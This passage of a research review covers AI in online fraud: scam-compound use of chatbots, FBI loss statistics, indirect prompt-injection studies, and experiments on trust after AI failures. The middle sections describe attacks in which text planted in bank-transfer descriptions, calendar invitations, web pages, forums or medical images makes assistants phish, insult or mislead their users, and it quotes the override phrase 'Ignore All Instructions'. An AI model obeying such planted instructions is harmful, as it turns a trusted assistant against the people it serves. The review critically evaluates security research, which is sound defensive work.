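This is striking evidence that a model can win a stranger's confidence, but the study has several limitations. The human partner recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, so some participants may have preferred the productivity app itself. The human partners were university recruits doing this as part of their normal work, and they lacked a real scammer's months of practice. The participants had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas most targets of a real scam never reply to the first message. Installing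 a free app is also a far smaller step than handing over savings.

### Inside the scam compounds

Much online fraud comes from compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal groups hold trafficked workers and force them to deceive people abroad. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in these compounds, from forced labourers to managers. They began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to polish drafts, translate, and write replies based on the conversation so far.

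Most of this looks like ordinary office work, such as translating a message into Portuguese. So the workers may seldom need prompt manipulation to get a chatbot to do it, as with the polite letter about a frozen account.

Former workers told Reuters much the same. Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who spent about four months in a compound on the border between Myanmar and Thailand, called ChatGPT "the most-used AI tool to help scammers do their thing". According to Frank on Fraud's *Most AI Chatbot’s Will Help Scammers Defraud Victims*, Reuters could not verify his claim, but two other men gave similar accounts. One of them said that ChatGPT let him court dozens of people at once and that its writing made victims trust the scammers more.

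These witnesses know the work firsthand, and their accounts agree. But the researchers reached many of them through charities and survivors' networks, so they are not a random sample of compounds, let alone of fraudsters. Their accounts show that some large operations use AI routinely, but not how much money it brings in, because low-level workers had little way of knowing that.

None of the insiders interviewed described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact and built trust, the stages easiest to automate. The insiders said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model through an API. Senior staff took over to extract the money, because a mistake then could waste weeks of preparation.

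This appears to contradict the estimate of a 50-fold gain in profit because that estimate compares software with skilled people who spend half an hour on each email, while the compounds compare it with captives. Prices have probably changed since these interviews, and police raids would also make software more attractive.

AI companies also report misuse of their services. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Reuters in 2025 that people were using Claude to make fraudulent messages more believable, and that AI was appearing at every stage of a scam. OpenAI reported that year that it had disrupted more than forty malicious networks, though not all of them were necessarily engaged in fraud. A company can see only what happens on its own service, and it knows only about the offenders it catches. Neither company's evidence covers a gang that runs an open model on its own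 machines.

BMO, a North American bank, was blocking 150,000 to 200,000 phishing emails to its employees each month in 2025. Lawrence Zelvin, who heads its cyberfraud unit, was convinced that criminals were using AI to work faster and with more sophistication. He is probably right, but the volume alone doesn't prove it, because banks can't see who or what wrote the messages.

### What the fraud figures count

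The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3 (2026), received 1,008,597 complaints for 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than the year before. It also published figures on AI for the first time. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports that 22,364 complaints, about 2% of the total, involved AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the total.

IC3 treats "AI Related" as a descriptor, a label for the medium or tool, rather than a crime type, and it can be selected only after another crime type. The label records a connection with AI, but does not mean that the fraud would have failed without it. A person who loses money to a well-written email usually does not know whether a model wrote it, while another may blame AI on a hunch. The FBI thinks the true figures could be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's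 cybercrime stats*.

The average loss in the AI-related complaints was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams, which are expensive with or without AI, accounted for $632 million of the $893 million, so the higher average doesn't show that AI doubles losses. The AI-related label also covers cloned voices, false identity documents and fake videos, so the share that involved a chatbot's writing is unknown.

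Phishing was the most common complaint in 2025, with 191,561 cases, yet it is not on IC3's list of the ten costliest crimes, the tenth of which cost $282 million. Part of the reason may be that a phishing message is often only the first step in a larger fraud. If a stolen password leads to a false invoice, the loss may appear under business email compromise, which cost $3 billion.

Trends over time are also hard to interpret. Heiding and colleagues cite a rise in phishing complaints from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023. By 2025 the number had fallen by more than a third, while chatbots improved and became far more popular. Few people would credit AI with that fall, and we should be equally cautious about blaming it for the rise in total losses.

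Americans aged 60 and over reported losses of $7.7 billion in 2025, up from just under $4.9 billion in 2024. AARP, the organisation for older Americans, puts the increase at about 60%, which is close to right. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives it as 37%. The number of complaints from this age group rose by 37%, from about 147,000 to 201,266, so the two measures were probably confused.

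### What would show that AI raised losses

To show that AI caused some of the increase, researchers would need to estimate what fraudsters would have stolen without it. They would first need better evidence of when criminals used AI. Records from seized computers, matched with AI companies' logs and victims' bank transfers, would be more reliable than a victim's guess.

They would also need a comparison. One possibility is language, since the compounds use ChatGPT to write to people in languages that their workers don't speak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losses grew by 60% in countries whose languages had previously kept scammers out, and by 30% in countries that they could already reach. If losses would otherwise have grown at the same pace in both, AI's contribution in the first group is

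60% − 30% = 30 percentage points

The assumption of equal growth is the weak point, because cryptocurrency prices, police raids, new scam compounds and people's willingness to report fraud all affect losses, and may affect them differently in each country. AI also helps scammers who write poor English, so it would affect the second group too, and the method would tend to underestimate its effect.

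Investigators could also track a criminal group's income after an AI company closes the group's accounts. A clear fall would suggest that the group had been making money by using the model. If income held steady, the group might have switched to another model, so investigators would need to know what its workers were using the following week.

Criminals can also gain without victims losing more. If a gang steals the same amount with half the staff, its profit rises but the FBI's total doesn't change.

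## How can planted instructions turn a trusted assistant against its own user?

A phishing email has to reach its victim and appear to come from someone the victim trusts. Indirect prompt injection can solve both problems, because the victim's assistant delivers the message. An attacker places text where the assistant will read it, and when the user asks an ordinary question, the attacker's message appears in the answer.

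### A transfer of two cents

In April 2026, the security company Blue41 described a test of planted instructions on the assistant in a European bank's app. The tester sent a customer €0.02 and wrote instructions in the transfer's description. Nothing happened until the customer asked the assistant about recent transactions. The software then added the transaction records, including the description, to the prompt, and the model followed the planted instructions. The customer saw what looked like a request from the bank to log in again.

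The attacker in this scenario needs only enough information to send the customer money, not malware or access to the customer's phone. The bank's filters missed the text because it looked like ordinary transaction data. According to Blue41, the bank has since fixed the weakness. Outsiders can't check this account because Blue41 doesn't name the bank. Blue41 also sells the kind of monitoring it recommends.

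However, a second security company, Positive Security, reports something similar. Its *Banking AI XSS* describes a test of a banking assistant with text planted in an uploaded PDF and in a payment reference. The planted instructions steered the assistant towards putting code for cross-site scripting (XSS) in its answer. XSS is an older attack in which a website runs a stranger's code in a visitor's browser. References in European transfers can hold only 140 characters, which leaves an attacker little room.

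### Borrowed trust

People who have learned to spot phishing check who sent a message and why it arrived. Neither check helps much here. The bank's customer has opened the real app and asked a question, so a request to confirm their identity is not surprising. The message can also mention real transactions, because the assistant has access to them even though the attacker doesn't know what they are.

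The same thing can happen with a general chatbot. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* describes web pages that cause ChatGPT to include phishing links and fake security alerts when a user asks it to summarize them. The alerts appear in ChatGPT's familiar format. eWeek calls this a "trust-transfer problem", because people who find ChatGPT helpful may also trust a link that a stranger wrote.

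An assistant can also make a stranger's message more persuasive by tailoring it to the user. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied sellers who plant instructions in their own product descriptions. The seller knows nothing about the user, but the instructions direct the assistant to recommend the product using whatever it knows about the user's needs, preferences and past experience. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the share of users who approved the product rose by 33.7, 47.0 and 77.4 percentage points in the three test environments.

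The product always met the user's basic requirements, but in a third of cases it was worse and more expensive than the alternatives. Because the attack did not depend on false claims about the product, a user could check every sentence of the recommendation, find it accurate, and still have received advice that served the seller. All the "users" in this experiment were language models, so the size of the effect on real shoppers could be very different.

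Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, tested only 15 people, who set up a Windows laptop for working from home with help from a chatbot. The chatbot gave good advice on the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give harmful advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters. Eight people followed all the bad advice, four followed some of it, and three followed none.

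Participants were most suspicious of the advice against encryption and screen locks, because it clashed with what they already knew. Most accepted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, which is wrong but sounds sensible. This makes it hard to rely on users to catch a compromised assistant, because people tend to consult assistants about things they don't know.

Lit and colleagues changed the model itself instead of planting text, but a user would not see the difference. A bigger limitation is that the researchers told participants to act on the chatbot's advice and gave them no web access, so some may have been obeying the researchers more than trusting the chatbot. No one received the same advice in an email or from a person, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it was more convincing because it came from an assistant.

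### Fourteen attacks on Google's assistants

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, using their own accounts. In most attacks, they put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the title and the instructions took effect.

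In one demonstration, Google Assistant read out abuse about the user and their family, along with an invented diagnosis. In another, the user thanked the assistant for listing the week's events, and it recommended investing in a Kickstarter project and gave a link. Other attacks deleted appointments, opened the windows of a flat with smart-home equipment, and streamed video of the user over Zoom.

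The researchers did not demonstrate phishing separately. They argue that the link in the spam could just as well have led to a fake login page, and that people trust Google's assistant more than they trust text messages or emails. The first point is hard to dispute, since the assistant displayed whatever link it was given. The second is plausible, but the study had no participants to test it with. The researchers also included disinformation in their list of 14 threats without demonstrating it again, because someone else had already done so in a blog post.

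Nassi and colleagues rated each threat with a method adapted from car security. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, which measure how easy an attack is in terms of equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and what the victim has to do. By their criteria, a typical attack scores

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". For phishing, the last score drops to 0 because the victim also has to type in a password or card number, and this lowers the average to about 2.2, or "likely". Impact is the worst of four kinds of damage: financial, operational, privacy and safety (including mental health). A grid then combines likelihood and impact into a rating.

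| Output | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Likely | Critical | Very high |
| Offensive speech | Very likely | Moderate | High |
| Spam | Very likely | Minor | Medium |
| Disinformation | Very likely | Negligible | Low |

"Very likely" here means the attack is easy, not that it happens often. The researchers did not count real attacks or report how often their own attempts failed. They report that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but 10 of the 14 threats on their list have that rating, which is 71%.

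The low rating for disinformation deserves more doubt. The study's text describes the impact as minor, which would make the risk medium on the researchers' grid, but their table lists the impact as negligible. In either case, the researchers considered only the effect on the user's mood. If an assistant gave a false warning about a medicine or a pension fund, it could seriously harm the user's health or savings.

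The researchers told Google about the attacks in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop defences. By June it had added confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers to detect planted instructions, so the original invitations probably no longer work. Google thanked the researchers in a statement but called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on its live products. The researchers estimate that a full set of defences would lower the risk of phishing to medium and that of offensive speech to low, but they did not repeat the attacks to check.

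### Phishing from the company's own address

A company's chatbot can send a phishing message to someone who has not asked it anything. Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty company Intigriti, presented several such weaknesses in customer service systems at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference in 2026. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes the talk.

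Many chatbots can email customers a copy of their conversation, and some can continue the conversation by email. In one case the system did not properly check who was writing to it, so an attacker could pose as a customer and get the chatbot to send that customer a phishing message from the company's support address. A recipient who checked the sender would find that the address was genuine.

This attack depended on both the wording of a prompt and a conventional flaw in how the system verified email. A company could fix that flaw without making its model any harder to manipulate.

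De Ceukelaire also found that some chatbots that look up answers on a company's website treated comments in its customer forum as company policy. After he posted a comment about a non-existent discount code, a chatbot could tell other customers about the code and cite the company's site as its source. The customers would have no reason to suspect that a stranger had made up the code, and the company would have to honour the discount or disappoint them.

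Companies paid more than $50,000 in rewards for the findings, which took a few weekends. This suggests the companies took the problems seriously, but the sum also covers worse flaws, such as ones that exposed customers' data. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire don't name the companies or say how many chatbots they tested, so readers can't tell from their account how common the phishing weakness is.

### Dangerous medical advice

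The best-known medical test is *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025), published in JAMA Network Open. The researchers wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient consults a chatbot. They ran each scenario three times on each of three small, cheap models, with and without planted instructions, producing 108 manipulated dialogues and 108 ordinary ones.

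Each dialogue had six turns. The patient described a complaint and then, in the third turn, asked about treatment. Software added hidden instructions to that message. The assistant gave its main recommendation in the fourth turn. The patient then asked whether the treatment was safe, and the assistant gave follow-up advice in the sixth turn.

For less dangerous recommendations, such as red ginseng for diabetes, the planted instructions used details of the patient's situation to make the advice sound reasonable. The most dangerous recommendations included thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant woman with nausea. For these, the instructions usually supplied invented research or guidelines attributed to a reputable source.

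| Model | Unsafe main recommendation | Unsafe advice in the sixth turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

Without planted instructions, the models made the unsafe recommendation in only 4 of 108 dialogues, so the instructions caused almost all of the effect. The attack failed six times, all with Claude 3 Haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. When Claude 3 Haiku did give unsafe advice, it often withdrew it later, while the other two models mostly kept to theirs after the patient had asked about safety.

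Lee and colleagues report success in 33 of 36 dialogues at the highest level of harm and in 42 of 45 at the level below. They seem to have swapped these figures, because they list five scenarios at the highest level and four at the next, which at nine dialogues per scenario makes 45 and 36. Both success rates are above 90% whether or not the figures were swapped.

How long the advice lasted depended on the subject. The models still recommended ginseng in the sixth turn in 41 of 45 dialogues, compared with 11 of 18 for drugs that are dangerous in pregnancy. They still recommended opioids for minor complaints in 18 of 36, but they also gave mildly inappropriate opioid advice in 10 of the 36 dialogues without the attack, so the attack accounts for only some of those 18 cases.

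The ginseng result may matter more in practice than the thalidomide one. Anyone can buy ginseng, but a patient would have to get thalidomide through a doctor or pharmacist, who could intervene. Supplement sellers would also have a motive to promote ginseng, while it is hard to see who would profit from the thalidomide advice. The ginseng attack worked every time, and in two of the scenarios the assistant recommended ginseng to people with cancer or blood in their stool, for whom a delay in treatment could be serious.

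In October 2025, the researchers repeated the thalidomide scenario with three leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four. In the fifth, Claude began to use the planted material and then corrected itself. None of the models recommended thalidomide without the planted instructions.

Those results show that cheap models are not the only vulnerable ones, but they do not give a reliable estimate of how often the attack succeeds. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%, and all the runs used the same scenario and a refined version of the attack. The main experiment also has less data than its 108 dialogues suggest, because they repeat only 12 scenarios.

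The article's conclusion that "medical LLMs" are highly vulnerable also goes a little too far. All six models were general-purpose, and the researchers accessed them directly rather than through a hospital's product with its own checks. No patients took part, so the study can't show how many people would have followed the advice.

### Hidden text in cancer images

Doctors can meet the same problem when a model helps them read images. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) asked four models to describe images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, including scans, photographs of melanomas and microscope slides. In 594 attacks, they added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. They placed it either in the accompanying text or in the image itself, sometimes in letters too small or faint for a person to notice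 easily.

| Model | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint or tiny text worked about as well as large text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text was less effective on the two Claude models. An instruction in the preceding image was also less effective than one in the image being examined.

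The first column is nearly as worrying as the second, because these models from 2024 missed between a sixth and two-fifths of obvious cancers without any interference. No hospital should have relied on them for a diagnosis. Every image showed a cancer, so the study couldn't test whether an attacker can make a model report a tumour in a healthy patient.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team, found that such attacks can make a model report something that isn't there as well as miss something that is. The team gave four models 100 short surgical video clips and asked, for example, whether there was any bleeding or whether a needle was still inside the patient. A false status message shown on screen throughout the clip reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 80% to 50% and Qwen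 2.5-VL's from 70% to 16%. When the clip showed no bleeding but the message reported some, Qwen's accuracy fell from 70% to 3%.

A message disguised as a reading from the surgical equipment misled OpenAI's o4-mini-high as badly as the obvious one. The model recognised bleeding in 50% of the clips that showed it, down from 80%.

But most of these messages gave no instructions. They stated a false finding, and the model relied on the text over the picture. A surgeon who saw the same message could be misled too, but would also see the blood. These messages work more like a fabricated recommendation in a discharge note than like the calendar attack, so training a model to ignore commands in its data might not prevent the problem.

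### What the attacker needs

These attacks differ greatly in how much the attacker must already control.

| Where the text goes | What the attacker needs | Result in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar invitation | The victim's email address | Offensive speech and spam |
| Description of a bank transfer | Enough information to send the victim money | A false request to log in |
| Web page | A page that the victim asks the assistant to summarise | Phishing links and fake alerts |
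| Company's customer forum | An account on the site | A discount code that doesn't exist |
| Medical image or video | Access to the file before the model receives it | Missed cancers and bleeding |
| Patient's message to a chatbot | Malicious code in the browser, or in software between the patient and the model | Dangerous medical advice |

The easiest routes require only an email address or an account on a website. Even these can meet obstacles, such as a calendar set to accept invitations only from known senders, but Nassi and colleagues think most people keep the default setting. They also point out that the attacker may be someone the victim already knows, such as a spouse, boss or colleague.

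The medical attacks require much more of the attacker. Clusmann and colleagues note that patients often bring images from outside practices on unprotected discs, where an insider or a criminal could alter them. Lee and colleagues assumed that a malicious browser extension or plug-in would change the patient's message before it reached the model. Such extensions exist, but an attacker who has one may not need prompt injection, because software that can rewrite a patient's message can often also rewrite the answer on the screen or steal the patient's passwords.

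Prompt injection would still give this attacker an advantage over crudely substituting text on the screen. If the patient asks whether the treatment is safe, the model will give a fluent, reassuring reply that fits the conversation. But the 94.4% figure applies only after an attacker has got into the patient's browser or the software behind the chatbot, so it is not a patient's chance of receiving such advice.

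The rate might also be lower if the instructions arrived in a web page or a medical record. In the study, they were part of the patient's own message, and developers train models to give a user's message more weight than a document. Lee and colleagues suggest that health records could carry similar attacks, but did not test this.

Tests that plant text in documents and other outside material do give lower success rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out a harmful action and concealed it from the user. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, found that 19.6% of its attacks succeeded on average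 when a language model judged the results, and 15.4% when fixed rules did.

The competition's thirtyfold lower success rate doesn't mean that planted text is thirty times less dangerous than the medical study suggests. The competition counted every failed experiment by people still looking for something that worked, while Lee and colleagues used instructions prepared in advance. The contestants could also see the whole conversation, which a real attacker normally can't.

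Many users can be at risk even when the success rate per attempt is low. An attacker can test invitations privately until one works, then send it to thousands of people who use the same assistant. An invitation that works on one of them will probably work on many.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of how often these attacks actually happen in medicine or what effects they have had. One reason may be that patients can't tell manipulated advice from an ordinary error.

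### Banking, insurance and law

Few comparable tests exist outside medicine. The two tests of banking assistants come from security companies. They show that an attack is possible but don't measure how often it succeeds.

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger financial test, mostly covers attacks that would harm the bank or insurer rather than its customers. It simulates 31 workplaces, including four in insurance, and includes 856 attempts to get AI agents to break the rules, for example by approving a fraudulent application. The attackers mostly addressed the agent themselves, impersonating someone in authority or appealing to its sympathy. Success rates ranged from 6.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50% for Qwen3-Max, and from 4.5% to 65.2% in the insurance scenarios alone. An agent that approves a false claim because a customer tells it to might also follow instructions in a claimant's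 documents, but *FinVault* offers no direct evidence about an insurer's assistant misleading its own customers.

In law, the attacker may be the other party to a contract. When a company asks an AI system to review that party's draft, the draft could contain a planted sentence that tells the system to overlook a clause unfavourable to the company. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), who work for a company that makes legal AI software, say in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* that few examples of this have been documented.

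Heimann and colleagues tested 11 filters that are meant to detect planted instructions. Contracts are a difficult case because they consist largely of legitimate instructions about what each party must do. Two of the filters flagged every one of 510 genuine public contracts. Another flagged none of them, but was no better than chance at telling a contract with a planted instruction from the original. The researchers did not measure how often a reviewing system would have obeyed a planted instruction and given a false answer to the lawyer relying on it.

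## Do offensive and misleading outputs reduce trust, and how far does the loss spread?

People trust an AI system less after they see it fail, and part of the loss spreads to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. If nobody notices a falsehood, trust stays too high until someone discovers it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with ordinary errors in imagined situations, so it is only indirect evidence about manipulated output.

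### Failures people see and failures they miss

Suppose a patient asks a hospital's AI assistant 100 questions, and 10 of the answers are false. If she notices only two of them, she will think the assistant is right 98% of the time, when it is actually right 90% of the time. Her trust has fallen, but it is still higher than the assistant's accuracy justifies.

A chatbot that swears at a user may lose more of her trust than one that gives her dangerous advice about a medicine, because she would notice every insult but might miss the bad advice. Planted falsehoods are usually meant to go unnoticed, and they often do. In one experiment on setting up a laptop, most people followed at least some of the chatbot's harmful advice.

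If the patient later learns about the other eight false answers, she will find that the assistant is wrong more often than she thought and that she can't count on herself to notice. Her trust may therefore fall further than if she had caught each error as it came. That could be an overreaction, or it could bring her trust to about the right level.

Surveys of trust are hard to interpret after an attack. If patients still trust a hospital's assistant, it may be reliable, or the attack may have fooled them. The hospital can only tell which by checking a sample of the answers and comparing their accuracy with the patients' trust.

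### Offensive jokes and ignored commands

*Off the Mark*, a Marketing Science Institute working paper by Mueller, Kuester and von Janda (2022), compared two kinds of visible failure. A technical error occurs when the assistant does not do what the user asked, and a social error occurs when it does the task but breaks a social norm.

In the first two of four experiments, 268 and 339 Americans respectively imagined asking a voice assistant to tell a joke in front of family and friends. They then rated how willing they would be to use it again, from 1 to 7.

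| What the assistant did | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up after three requests | 3.44 | 3.35 |
| Did not respond at all | 3.41 | 3.52 |
| Told an offensive joke about blondes | 5.37 | 4.62 |
| Told a joke that demeaned people of colour | 3.46 | 2.35 |

The joke about blondes did much less damage than no joke. The racist joke did about as much damage as silence in the first experiment and clearly more in the second.

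In both of Mueller and colleagues' experiments, people liked the assistant slightly less after the joke about blondes than after a harmless one (5.52 against 5.84, and 5.10 against 5.32). Either gap could be chance, but with only 50 to 70 people in each group, the experiments could easily have missed a small drop in liking. Their conclusion that people do not distinguish between an assistant that makes a minor social error and one that makes no error therefore goes too far.

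In the third experiment, 301 people rated their trust in an assistant before and after imagining a request for music. The experiment measured cognitive trust, which is confidence that the assistant can do its job, separately from affective trust, which is confidence that it cares about the user. Cognitive trust ended at 3.43 when the assistant ignored several commands, 4.50 when it played a song with explicit lyrics and 5.16 when it played an ordinary pop song. Affective trust ended at 2.71, 3.73 and 3.93 respectively, and the last two are too close to tell apart. People seem to have taken the explicit song as a sign of poor judgement more than of ill will.

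On these results, DPD's chatbot may have lost more goodwill by failing to find a parcel than by swearing.

In the fourth experiment, however, an offensive answer could be worse than none. Its 337 participants imagined asking an assistant for gift ideas. In the social-error version, the assistant suggested a T-shirt with a slogan about hitting a woman, socks with marijuana leaves and a calendar of nude pictures. At an average level of perceived severity, people were 0.91 points less willing to use the assistant again after these suggestions than after no suggestions (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.58).

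The gap disappeared when the assistant explained that it had based its choices on the user's search history and customer ratings. Mueller and colleagues recommend such explanations. But the gap closed partly because an assistant that explained its method and then suggested nothing seemed less useful than one that gave no explanation.

### When more is at stake

In *When Chatbots Cause Trouble*, Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues measured brand avoidance, a customer's intention to stay away from a company. They used a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean stronger avoidance. In their first experiment, 286 business students in Asia looked at a chat in which a fictional restaurant's agent failed to book them a table. The agent was a person, a chatbot with a human name and picture, or a plain chatbot. Some students imagined an ordinary dinner and others a wedding anniversary. In the third experiment,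 176 patients at a large South Asian hospital imagined a fictional clinic's chatbot failing to book a follow-up appointment, either for a toothache or after heart bypass surgery.

| Agent that failed | Ordinary dinner | Anniversary | Toothache | Heart surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5.54 | 5.04 | not tested | not tested |
| Humanlike chatbot | 5.63 | 5.61 | 3.66 | 3.04 |
| Plain chatbot | 5.86 | 6.02 | 3.97 | 5.07 |

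Higher stakes widened the differences between agents but did not consistently increase brand avoidance, although Kuanr and colleagues conclude that they make it worse. In the restaurant, the students reacted to the chatbots in much the same way whatever the occasion. The gap between chatbots and people widened mainly because the students were more lenient towards a person who had let them down on their anniversary. In the hospital, where the high-stakes case was heart surgery, higher stakes made patients much more likely to avoid the clinic after a plain chatbot failed them, but less likely to avoid it after a humanlike chatbot did.

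Nobody in these experiments saw a successful booking, so the scores allow a comparison of agents after a failure but don't measure how much the failure itself reduced trust. Some participants might have wanted to avoid a restaurant with a plain chatbot even if the booking had succeeded.

The second experiment, with 169 people in the UK, suggests that a chatbot's manner matters as much as its appearance. The humanlike chatbot did better than the plain one when both were chatty and friendly (4.92 against 5.66, where lower is better), but not when both were businesslike (5.24 against 5.33). Kuanr and colleagues advise managers to prefer humanlike chatbots. This may protect the brand, but the humanlike chatbot had failed as completely as the plain one, so the extra goodwill did not reflect better service. If a hospital followed this advice, its patients could trust its chatbot more than they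 should.

The advice may also backfire. De Freitas (2025) writes in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* that one way consumers react to AI failures is to judge humanised AI more harshly. Both findings may hold if people condemn a humanlike chatbot more strongly but remain willing to deal with the company.

*Chatbots and mental health* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2023) examined companion AIs, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner. A small but appreciable share of real conversations involved a mental health crisis, and the chatbots often failed to recognise signs of distress or respond appropriately. In an experiment, consumers reacted negatively to both risky and merely unhelpful answers, a reaction the researchers see as a threat to the companies' reputations. These failures occurred when users were asking for help, without any attempt to trick the chatbot.

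### Why one insult can outweigh a hundred good answers

Suppose a customer has received 100 answers from a bank's chatbot, one of them bad, and then gets another bad one. Her estimate of its error rate moves from

1/100 = 1% to 2/101 ≈ 2%

A long-standing user who only counts errors has little reason to change her behaviour. The participants in the experiments reacted far more strongly, partly because they had started using the voice assistant only a few minutes earlier, so one ignored command was most of what they knew about it. The experiments therefore probably overstate the loss of trust among long-standing users.

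Errors also differ in cost. If the first bad answer wasted £1 worth of the customer's time and the second lost her £1,000, the error rate she sees has doubled, but the average cost per answer has risen from one penny to nearly £10.

An insult may also be evidence about the kind of system she is dealing with. Imagine a new customer who thinks there is a 95% chance that the bank has guarded its chatbot well, in which case it insults a polite customer once in 100,000 answers. She gives a 5% chance to its being badly guarded, in which case it does so once in 100. After one unprovoked insult, the probability that it is badly guarded becomes

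(0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.00001) ≈ 98%

The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is sound. Even a good chatbot sometimes gets a branch's opening hours wrong, so that kind of mistake is only weak evidence that a chatbot is bad. A good chatbot so rarely insults anyone that a single insult can reasonably change her mind.

Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the summary of a study in which people assumed that whatever is hard for a human is hard for an AI. When a system failed at something people find easy, they inferred too much about its performance elsewhere. A person who can't count the letters in a word probably can't explain a mortgage, but a language model that miscounts the letters may well be able to. The customer would therefore be wrong to conclude from a silly mistake that everything else the chatbot has told her is unreliable.

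### What people say and what they do

Stated trust is what people report in a questionnaire, while reliance is whether they use a system and act on its answers. The two can diverge even within a single survey. In the music experiment by Mueller and colleagues, people rated the assistant that ignored them as far less competent than the one that played explicit lyrics (2.92 against 4.29), but they were only slightly less willing to use it again (3.80 against 4.26). The evidence for the second difference is also weaker than the reported p-value of 0.041 suggests, because that value comes from a one-sided test, which considers only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.08.

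People's stated willingness to use an assistant again may not match what they later do. Seven weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts, X users were still tagging it in millions of posts a week. We can't tell whether use had fallen without a comparable figure from June, and some of those users were no doubt mocking it, but many people were still asking it questions.

Such gaps have several causes. A person who says she distrusts AI may use it for a recipe because a bad dinner would do her little harm, which is hardly trust if trust means taking a risk. She may rely on a tool because her employer requires it. Someone else may say he trusts a chatbot and still check every answer. Some people in the laptop experiment may only have been obeying the researchers.

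Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Transference* that citizens often have no choice about using an algorithm. People claiming unemployment benefit, for example, can't ask for a person to calculate it instead. They can only decide whether to apply, so a government agency could lose a great deal of trust without losing many users.

Even a good measure of reliance does not show whether trust is calibrated. Following 90% of a chatbot's advice could be sensible or reckless, so a tester needs to know how often people follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice. If a loss of trust leads people to reject both equally, they have become more cautious but no better at telling good advice from bad.

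### From one algorithm to another

Longoni and colleagues ran 13 studies with 3,724 people to find out whether a failure in one place damages trust elsewhere. In the first study, 205 Americans read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had dropped from 56 hours a week to 32. Some were told that an algorithm had made the cut, and others that a person had. They rated how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, would miscalculate benefits in Kentucky.

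The average was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was similar in a sample that matched the US population (4.81 against 4.30) and among people who worked or had trained in technology (5.30 against 4.78). Longoni and colleagues call this algorithmic transference and attribute it to a belief that algorithms are much alike. In another study, 502 people gave algorithms that do this kind of work an average similarity rating of 5.60, compared with 4.46 for people who do it. Participants who scored higher on a 16-question AI quiz generalised just as much.

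Because everyone in these studies read about a failure, the studies can't fully rule out that people simply expect algorithms to do worse. One study makes that explanation much less likely. When the researchers added that each state uses different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common, the rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. If people simply expected algorithms to do worse, that information should not have lowered the rating so much.

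A bank or hospital could not always honestly give the same reassurance. Many chatbots run on the same few models, and Mindgard's jailbreak for ChatGPT also worked on Grok. A customer who hears that someone has manipulated another bank's assistant therefore has some reason to worry about her own bank's. But products built on closely related models can differ widely, as Copilot and ChatGPT did in the health tests, so how much she should worry depends on safeguards she can't see.

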